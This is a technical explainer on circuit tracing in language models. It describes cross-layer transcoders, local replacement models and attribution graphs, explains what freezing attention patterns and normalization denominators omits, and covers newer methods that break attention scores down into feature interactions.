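# What is lost when a language model is explained through a replacement model with frozen attention

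## The replacement model and the graph built from it

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. The parts of a large network are hard to interpret directly, so researchers use a replacement model. They swap some parts of the network for more interpretable ones, hold others fixed, and trace the output back through the modified network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the method in March 2025, and several other groups have since built their own versions.

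On the prompt under study, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network, because its builders add a correction for any difference between the two. Strictly speaking, the explanation describes the replacement model. How much of it holds for the original network depends on what the builders replaced, held fixed and corrected.

### What the original network computes

Language models of the kind discussed here are transformers, and the usual terms for their internal parts come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for every position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the current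 vector by a matrix to get its input, and writes to the stream by adding its result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The attribution graphs described below depend on this fact.

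Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Writing $x_s$ for the residual stream at position $s$, and leaving out some scaling, a head adds the following at position $t$:

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s\right)$$

The numbers $\alpha_{t,s}$ are the attention pattern, the weights the head gives to earlier positions. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines these weights, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Researchers call these two halves of the head the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The OV circuit is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. The QK circuit is nonlinear because it multiplies the stream by itself and then applies a softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one.

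The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Another nonlinear step comes before most layers. The network divides the stream by a measure of its size, the normalization denominator, to keep the numbers in a workable range.

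### From neurons to transcoder features

Many neurons in a language model's MLP layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Explaining a layer by describing what each neuron responds to therefore mostly fails. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

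Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, for instance five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but the interference is small when few features are active together. The networks were small and the data synthetic, and the researchers say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks. But if something similar happens in a large language model, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis,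 and a researcher needs a way to recover the underlying directions.

A transcoder is one such way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a much wider layer to imitate an MLP layer while keeping most of its units at zero on any given token:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how strongly the feature activates. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, is scaled by the activation and added to the output. Training penalizes the total activation of the features and the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output.

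An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, has nearly the same form, but it reconstructs the very activations it takes in. That gives readable features at one place in the network without saying how the MLP computes new ones from them. To connect a feature before the MLP with a feature after it, a researcher still has to go through all the neurons in between, and the strength of the connection changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the computation itself. For two features at the same position, the earlier one's direct contribution to the later one is

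$$(\text{activation of the earlier feature}) \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector})$$

The activation depends on the prompt, while the dot product is a fixed number computed from the weights. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

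A transcoder whose features write only to the output of their own layer is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Anthropic's researchers prefer the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to all later layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported the first experiments with CLTs in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Their motivation was that the same information often persists through many layers, so separate dictionaries for each layer contain many near-copies of one feature, linked by a long chain of arrows. A CLT can replace that chain with a single node. They also warned that the resulting causal account probably differs from the one in the underlying model.

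Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the March 2025 paper, define the CLT as follows. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations at that layer are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU gives zero below a threshold and leaves the number unchanged above it. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of every earlier one:

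$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ and this is a PLT again. The training loss has a reconstruction part and a sparsity part:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \|\, a_i^\ell \right)$$

The first sum measures how far the reconstructions are from the true MLP outputs $y^\ell$. The second adds a penalty for each active feature $i$, weighted by the length of its decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more than a moderately active one, and the sum is roughly a count of active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

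Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for 18L, an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of the time. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for 18L and 235 for Haiku. CLTs do shorten paths, as Lindsey and colleagues hoped. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs of the same total size.

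CLTs take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a decoder for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 2-million-feature CLT for a 2-billion-parameter open model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-center chip, and that training a 5-million-feature CLT for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours. This is partly why much open work uses PLTs.

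### The replacement model and the local replacement model

Once trained, the transcoders can be put into the network in two ways. The two have similar names and are easy to confuse, but the claims one can make about them are very different.

The replacement model is the original network with each MLP output swapped for its reconstruction. Everything else runs as usual, so the attention heads recompute their patterns from the altered residual stream. An error in an early reconstruction therefore changes the inputs to later heads and features, which causes further errors. The features also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, which came only from the original network. In Ameisen and colleagues' test, the replacement model built from the largest CLT for 18L had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that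 the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Half is impressive for a network with all its MLP layers removed. It is not good enough for explaining a specific output, since for any given prompt there is a fair chance that the replacement model would have said something else. So for each prompt they build a second object, the local replacement model, with three changes:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record all its attention patterns. The local replacement model uses these recorded weights and never computes its own.
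2. They do the same with the normalization denominators.
3. At every layer and position they add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, the part of the true MLP output that the features failed to reconstruct.

The replacement model matches the original exactly at every layer. The embeddings are the same, and the first attention layer has the same inputs and weights, so it gives the same output. The features then activate as they did on the original's activations, and their reconstruction plus the error term equals the true MLP output by definition. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original, and so on up to the logits.

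| | Original network | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | neurons | transcoder features | transcoder features plus error terms |
| Attention patterns | computed | computed | fixed at recorded values |
| Normalization denominators | computed | computed | fixed at recorded values |
| Same output as the original? | – | on about half of the test prompts (18L, largest CLT) | always, on its one prompt |
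| Usable on other prompts? | yes | yes | no, needs rebuilding |

The recorded attention patterns and the error terms in the last two rows both come from one run of the original network, so they no longer apply if a word in the prompt changes.

### Building the attribution graph

With the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is the JumpReLU inside each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition. The attribution graph records those operations for one prompt.

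The graph has four types of node. Each token of the prompt gets an embedding node, each feature gets a node at every position where it is active, and each error term gets an error node. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens. In *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released, these are by default the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95% of the probability.

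An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ and has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a linear weight. For two CLT features,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before layer $\ell_t$, where $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ collects all the linear routes from the source's position to the target's. Along a route, the vector either stays at its position in the residual stream, unchanged, or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies it by that head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. If the two features are at the same position and no head is involved, $J$ leaves the vector unchanged apart from the fixed normalization,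 and the formula reduces to the dot product of Dunefsky and colleagues. If the source is at an earlier position, the formula includes at least one recorded attention weight as a fixed number. $J$ excludes routes through other features because those features have their own nodes and edges.

Embedding and error nodes work the same way, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the scaled decoder vectors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because they stand for computation that the features missed and the graph contains nothing to trace them back to.

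The most useful property of the graph is that the edges into a feature add up. A feature's pre-activation $h_t$, meaning its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold, is the product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is itself a sum of everything written so far, so the product splits into one term per source:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

As an invented example, suppose a "basketball" feature has a threshold of 2 and three incoming edges: +3 from a feature for a player's name, +1.5 from a feature for the word "sport", and −0.5 from an error node. The edges sum to a pre-activation of 4, which is above the threshold, so the feature activates at 4. Without the first edge, the pre-activation would be 1 and the feature would be inactive. The edges add linearly to give the pre-activation, but the threshold that turns it into an activation is nonlinear.

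A program computes all the edges into one node with a single backward pass that treats the fixed quantities as constants, and it repeats this for each feature and output node. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph, usually to about a tenth of its nodes, before anyone looks at it.

### A first reading: Michael Jordan

Ameisen and colleagues give 18L the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model completes it with "basketball" at 65% confidence. To make the graph easier to read, they group features with similar roles into supernodes and label each group by hand.

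Two main paths lead to the answer. One runs from the tokens "plays" and "sport" to features for sport in general and for naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other selects basketball among them. It runs from features active on "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball, which have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to "football". Some feature groups, including the "Michael Jordan" one, also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. These edges represent information that attention heads carried to the output without passing through another feature.

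This explanation is sensible, and when the researchers suppressed either group of features in the original network, the effects fitted two parallel paths. But the labels simplify the groups. The group for the name includes a feature for the word "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads at the end of the prompt drew on the position of "Jordan".

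A graph like this covers one run of the model. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations compares attribution graphs to "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a network got from 57 + 39 to its answer without showing how it adds two arbitrary numbers. Likewise, the Jordan graph shows how this prompt led to "basketball", but not how the network stores which sports athletes play.

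### Why researchers accept the freeze

The main reason for holding the attention patterns fixed is that a "direct effect" would otherwise be hard to define. The step still seems drastic, because attention is one of the two main kinds of computation in a transformer.

Suppose a feature contributes both to what a head copies and to where the head attends. The head's output multiplies the two together, and the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the others. The feature's effect then depends on the size of the change considered and on the activations of all the other features, so no single number can serve as the edge weight, and the edges into a node would no longer add up to its value. Freezing the attention pattern removes both problems. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) state in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the direct effects are exact, conditional on the attention patterns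 and the normalization denominators.

Other methods for finding feature circuits were either slower or less accurate. Hanna and colleagues recount that early work set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the network, which takes one run per active feature. Faster gradient-based methods gave lower-quality estimates.

Freezing attention also predates transcoders. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in 2021 as a thought experiment. They imagined running a network once to record its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. This separates the question of what the network does given where it attends from the question of why it attends there. But the method only worked for small models without MLP layers, which they left out partly because they had had much less success understanding them. In 2024, Dunefsky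 and colleagues extended the approach by using transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and traced contributions through attention heads with the attention weights taken as given.

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic listed three ways to handle attention in a CLT-based analysis: treat the attention pattern observed for the prompt as fixed, train further crosscoders on the attention outputs, or develop interpretable replacements for the attention layers. The March 2025 paper took the first approach and added error nodes, a new pruning method and an interactive viewer. It left the question of why the network attends where it does to future work.

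Later work has mostly kept this design. The circuit-tracer library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen used it on the open Qwen-3 family. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same construction to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. It gives the same reason for freezing attention, which is that this makes the model locally linear around the input.

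### Output, coverage and steps

The exact match is not evidence that the local replacement model is a good account of the original network, because it would hold for any transcoder. If a transcoder were so badly trained that all its features stayed at zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs and the logits would still match exactly. The graph would then contain tokens and error nodes with no features between them.

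Checking whether the output matches is therefore informative only for the replacement model without corrections, whose output can differ from the original model's and, for 18L, did so about half the time. For the local replacement model, the useful measure is how much of the computation the features cover and how much the error terms fill in. Ameisen and colleagues score this by the share of influence in the graph that comes from error nodes. They discuss both output matching and feature coverage as questions of sufficiency.

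Even a CLT with good coverage may not follow the same steps as the original model. It could reconstruct every MLP output perfectly on its training data but compute them differently, and the graph would then be complete but wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness, and compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point and so predicts the effect of small changes correctly. The construction of the local replacement model does not guarantee this. Its attention patterns and error terms are constants, so they do not respond when a feature changes, whereas the original network's attention heads and MLP layers do.

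The practical test is to make the same change in both networks and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with attention held fixed in the original as well. The responses were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over later layers.

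## What freezing attention patterns removes from the explanation

The local replacement model holds attention weights constant. In the original network these weights depend on the features, so a graph built from the replacement model cannot show that dependence. The resulting omission ranges from a detail on some prompts to nearly everything the researcher wanted to know on others.

### Content and weights

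Take one attention head at one position in the text. Write $v_j$ for what its OV circuit would copy from position $j$, and $s_j$ for the attention score, the number that the QK circuit gives that position before the softmax. The softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$, and the head's output is

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A small change in the residual stream can alter the content $v_j$, the scores $s_j$ or both. By the product rule, the output changes by

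$$do = \sum_j \alpha_j\, dv_j \;+\; \sum_j d\alpha_j\, v_j, \qquad d\alpha_j = \alpha_j\Big(ds_j - \sum_k \alpha_k\, ds_k\Big)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the content with the attention weights held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights with the content held fixed. Freezing attention sets every $d\alpha_j$ to zero, so the local replacement model keeps only the first sum.

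The formula for $d\alpha_j$ also shows that the weight on a position grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average rise across all positions. A feature can therefore reduce the attention on one word just by raising the score of another.

Suppose an attention head can attend to two positions, with scalar values of 1 and 0 and attention scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881. A marker feature at the first position supplies the whole score of 2 but none of the value, and another feature there supplies the value of 1. In the attribution graph, the value feature gets an edge of 0.881 and the marker gets an edge of zero. But removing the marker from the original network makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5, so the output drops to 0.5.

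The edges in this graph still add up to 0.881, as they should, so there is no remainder to assign to an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of influence that comes from error nodes, so their measure does not reflect the omission.

An edge can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the marker also lowers the value by 0.1, and the other feature supplies 1.1 to compensate. The marker's edge is now −0.088, so the marker appears to lower the output slightly. Removing it from the original network gives an output of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, which is 0.33 lower than before, so the marker actually raises the output.

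Adding the second sum back in as an extra linear term repairs this only for small changes. In the first version of the example, the output rises by about 0.105 per unit of score, so the linear term predicts that removing the marker's 2 units lowers the output by 0.21, but the actual drop is 0.381. If the marker had supplied a score of 6, the linear term would predict a drop of 0.015, because the weight is already so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely move it. The actual drop would be 0.498.

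The loss is especially large for features at the position that does the attending. A head computes its scores by multiplying the stream at that position with the stream at each earlier one, but it copies content only from the positions it attends to. So unless the head attends to its own position, the current position affects the head's output only through the scores, and the graph omits that effect entirely.

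### Graphs that miss the main step

The same thing happens in real graphs, and some of the clearest examples are in the March 2025 paper. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. A researcher can see from the graph that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier in the text.

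That is true, but the text contains a dozen other words, and the graph doesn't show why the model repeated this one. Researchers already knew the likely reason from much smaller models. Some attention heads, called induction heads, attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. In the terms of the invented example, the value comes from "Sally" and the score from "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues point out that older methods could reveal this in a two-layer model, so one could see their method as a step backwards on this prompt.

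With "Sally", a reader who knows about induction heads can fill in the gap. The gap in the second example is harder to fill. The researchers asked Haiku "In what year did World War II end?" and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C. Haiku answered B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", along with a direct path from the token "B" itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A model that always picked the second option could produce much the same graph, and a researcher would presumably want to distinguish that model from one that identified the right year.

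The researchers had to search by hand to find three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and their interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The manual search was necessary because attention was frozen. The pruning program keeps nodes according to their influence on the output along the graph's paths, and a feature that matters only through its effect on attention has no such path. Freezing attention can therefore remove the feature itself from the graph, as well as the edge that would show its effect.

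From the three features, Ameisen and colleagues guessed that heads attend to the option marked as correct. They also mention that the network might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use it to retrieve the letter directly. Their graph could not show which of the two mechanisms the network uses.

The third example, a missing contribution, is less clear-cut. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model 18L completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying that word's first letter, but "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend. They may be right, but the word may also contribute little because the N is already in the prompt. A near-zero edge is consistent with both explanations.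 Their intervention experiments can't distinguish between the two either, because those experiments also kept attention at its recorded values.

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They say they focused on case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation. This is a sensible way to demonstrate a new method, but it means the published successes don't show how often the method would work on a random prompt. The researchers suspect that attention is the crux across a wide variety of prompts, but they don't estimate the share.

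Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later recovered much of the missing mechanism for "Sally" and for the multiple-choice question by breaking the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

### Which head carried the effect

Kamath and colleagues describe a second loss, which would remain even if someone explained every attention pattern. In the graph, an edge between features at two positions is a single number that stands for everything attention heads carried from one to the other.

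This number is a sum over paths. At each layer between the two features, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, a gap of five layers allows $13^5$, or about 371,000, sequences of these choices, not counting the different positions a path could visit. The count grows exponentially with the gap. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders do not solve this problem.

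Adding the paths together hides how much each attention head contributed. If one head contributes +3 to an edge and another contributes −2.5, the graph shows +0.5, which looks like a minor connection. If two prompts produce the same edge through different heads, the edges look identical.

When a model produces an antonym, an attention head may be what turns a meaning into its opposite. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). The original graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, so the change happens somewhere along those edges. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that certain heads invert the meaning of what they copy, but they could not check this because the graph did not identify any heads.

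Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured how many attention heads can contribute to a single connection in a graph. They trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and built a graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In this graph, features for "large" connect directly to the logit for "small". They measured each head's contribution by computing the strength of the connection with and without the paths through that head, and taking the difference. More than forty of the model's 144 heads were needed to account for 80% of the connection, which the graph shows as a single arrow.

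Draye and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 to use as few attention connections as possible while predicting text almost equally well. It kept 0.22% of its attention connections and had a prediction loss of 3.50, against 3.48 for the original. In this sparse version, five heads accounted for 80% of the same connection. Over ten graphs from several tasks, covering 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions than in the original.

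The comparison suggests that much of the spread in ordinary GPT-2 is unnecessary for the task. But it doesn't make the original's graph easier to read, because the extra training made the sparse version a different network. In ordinary GPT-2 the edge does depend on forty-odd heads, and calculating their shares for one graph took several hours.

### Frozen normalization denominators

The other frozen quantity gets much less discussion. With $x$ for the residual stream and $r$ for its normalization denominator, a small change in the stream affects the next layer's input in two ways:

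$$d\!\left(\frac{x}{r}\right) = \frac{dx}{r} - \frac{x\,dr}{r^2}$$

Freezing the denominator keeps the first term and drops the second. For example, if the whole stream doubles, $r$ also doubles in the original network, so the next layer receives the same input as before. In the local replacement model, $r$ stays fixed, so the next layer's input doubles.

The graph omits how features weaken each other by lengthening the residual stream vector. Suppose the vector has two perpendicular components, 3 in a direction that a later feature reads and 4 in a direction that it ignores. If normalization divides by the vector's length, $r = 5$, the later feature reads 3/5 = 0.6. Without the component of 4, the length falls to 3 and the feature reads 1. Whatever wrote the 4 reduced the later feature's input by 40%, yet its edge to that feature is zero.

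There is some reason to think that networks use this effect. In many language models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in 18L too. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner, who observed the growth in three other model families. On this conjecture, a layer can suppress old information by writing new information at a larger scale, so that normalization shrinks the old, instead of writing the negative of the old information. The recorded denominators reflect this shrinking, so the edges from old features are correctly small, but the graph has no edges to show which newer features shrank them.

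The loss is probably modest for one feature at a time, because a single feature is a small part of a long vector. It is probably greater for large interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model, the directions of the effects agreed much better than their sizes did. They suspect, but have not measured, that the missing denominators are the reason. This explanation fits the formula, because the denominators stop a large addition to the stream from having a proportionally large effect.

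### How strongly single features steer attention

The failed graphs show that freezing attention can remove the crux of a computation, but not whether features that steer attention are common or rare. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for such features directly in the weights of three open models. Their features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, not from transcoders.

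For each feature, they took the decoder vector, which the feature writes to the stream, and multiplied it by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. The query matrix acts on the position that attends, the key matrix acts on the positions it might attend to, and together they make up $W_{QK}$. The multiplication gave an attention score for every pair of features without using any text. A softmax over those scores then gave the share of attention that each feature, as a query, would give to every other feature, as a key.

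A feature counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give over 95% of its attention to ten keys. It counted as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that would attend to it most would give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

Liu and Deng checked these predictions in the two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the text that most strongly activates a flagged feature, set the feature to zero, and measured how attention changed in the head where they had predicted an effect. Then they did the same with a comparison feature that was active at the same position. Its decoder vector was within 5% of the flagged feature's in length, but it was neither a specialist nor a hub in any head. This is a good control because any vector added to the stream will disturb attention a little, and the comparison shows how much of that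 comes from size alone. They repeated the test in 35 combinations of model, layer and role, with up to 100 pairs of features in each.

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted role | changes where its own position attends | changes how much attention its position receives |
| Share of features in Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Share in Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Share in Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 0.85% |
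| Median effect relative to the comparison feature | 43 to 2,161 times | 9 to 37 times |
| Pairs in which the flagged feature had the larger effect | 93–100% | 88–98% |

The ratios are large partly because the comparison features do almost nothing to attention. The absolute effects are smaller than the ratios suggest. For query specialists, Liu and Deng measured the KL divergence between the attention weights before and after, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The medians ranged from 0.010 to 0.246, and most were below 0.06. For a head like the one in the invented example, a divergence of 0.03 would mean that the weight on the first position fell from 0.88 to about 0.79. That shift is noticeable but much smaller than the drop to 0.5 that removing the marker caused. For key hubs, the median change in incoming attention, averaged over all later positions,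 was at most 0.003. This measure ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show how often attention fell, as it should have if the feature was attracting it.

The shares in the table also need some caution. Liu and Deng compared every feature with the whole dictionary, whereas only a small fraction of features are active on any real token. They acknowledge that their cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. Llama's larger dictionary may also have split single roles among several features, none of which passes the cutoff alone. The intervention tests used each feature's most favorable text.

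Even so, the result matters for attribution graphs because it indicates that the loss is very uneven. Two features can write vectors of the same length at the same position, yet one barely changes the next layer's attention while the other changes it a hundred times as much. Edge weights don't reflect this difference. In the two Gemma models, features that clearly promote a set of related tokens tended to take part in attention less than features without such an obvious meaning. So the features whose effects a frozen graph misses may often be hard to label anyway. In the early layers of Llama, the pattern was reversed for features that recognize input tokens.

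The study does not report what share of the explanation is lost in an average attribution graph. It examined one layer at a time and did not follow the changed attention through to the output.

### Why freeze attention anyway

Most researchers who use the method know what freezing attention leaves out and do it anyway. Their best argument is that the problem can be split into two steps, an approach Elhage and colleagues explored in 2021. Researchers first explain what the network does given its attention patterns, then explain the patterns. Hanna and Ameisen make this argument for freezing attention, writing that knowing the precise effects while ignoring contributions to the attention patterns is "often useful in practice".

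Freezing attention patterns is still standard. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention and normalization as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, and describes the limitation in almost the same terms as the language-model work. The graph shows where information flows through attention but does not explain why the model attends there, which the paper calls a separate and harder problem.

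The derivation helps to say when this is harmless. Substituting the formula for $d\alpha_j$ into the dropped sum turns it into

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)\,ds_j$$

The effect that freezing removes is zero if the feature doesn't change the attention scores or raises them all equally. It is also zero if every position with any attention weight contributes the same content, since moving attention between those positions then doesn't change the head's output. A head that always attends to the previous word, whatever that word is, comes close to meeting the first condition.

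Freezing attention seems to lose little in Hanna and Ameisen's own work. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" are active at the last position, before the model has written either word, and they feed into features for saying "an". When the researchers set such planning features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences the models had got wrong, performance improved a lot, while doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. Attention has to bring the job description to the last position, and the graph does not explain why it does. But the researchers were asking how a word the model has not yet written can affect the one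 before it, and this happens among features at a single position.

Arithmetic is similar. When Haiku completes "36+59=", attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign. Some features at that position combine the final digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the answer's rough size. The heads have only two numbers to attend to, so which one a head attends to matters little.

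The two steps cannot always be separated. For a head to attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, an earlier head must move information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". That transfer belongs to the first step, because it moves content under fixed weights. But it affects the output only by changing a later head's scores, so the first step attributes none of the output to it. A researcher who did only the first step would not know that anything at "Sally" was left to explain.

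Freezing attention probably removes the most from the explanation when the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to find it, as when it repeats the right name or chooses the right option. It should remove less when the model has to work out something that the prompt does not contain.

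## Methods that explain where attention goes

An attribution graph with frozen attention does not show why each head attended where it did or which heads carried each edge. Kamath and colleagues found a way to compute both from the original network's weights and activations and add the results to the graph. Other researchers have replaced the attention layers with more readable ones, as they had already done with the MLP layers, or retrained the network so that there is less attention to explain.

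### Breaking an attention score into feature pairs

The softmax makes attention weights hard to break down, because each weight depends on the scores of all positions. A single score is much simpler. When a head attends from position $q$ to position $k$, the score before the softmax is, leaving out some scaling,

$$S_{q,k} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. So if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a part of the first vector with a part of the second.

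Kamath and colleagues get the parts from sparse autoencoders, which they train on the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder expresses the stream as a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ times their activations, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Multiplying out gives

$$S_{q,k} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; \sum_i a_i\, v_i^\top W_{QK} b \;+\; \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; b^\top W_{QK} b \;+\; R$$

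where $R$ collects every term that contains an error. The terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. A program sorts the terms by size, and a researcher reads the largest ones. Each pairs something at the attending position (the query side) with something at the attended position (the key side).

Suppose a score of 4 consists of 3 from a query-side feature paired with a key-side feature, 0.6 from the query-side bias paired with the same key-side feature, and 0.4 from errors. Removing the query-side feature lowers the score by 3, and removing the key-side feature lowers it by 3.6. Removing both also lowers it by 3.6, because both features' totals include the term worth 3. Totals for single features therefore can't be added together, so the method lists pairs.

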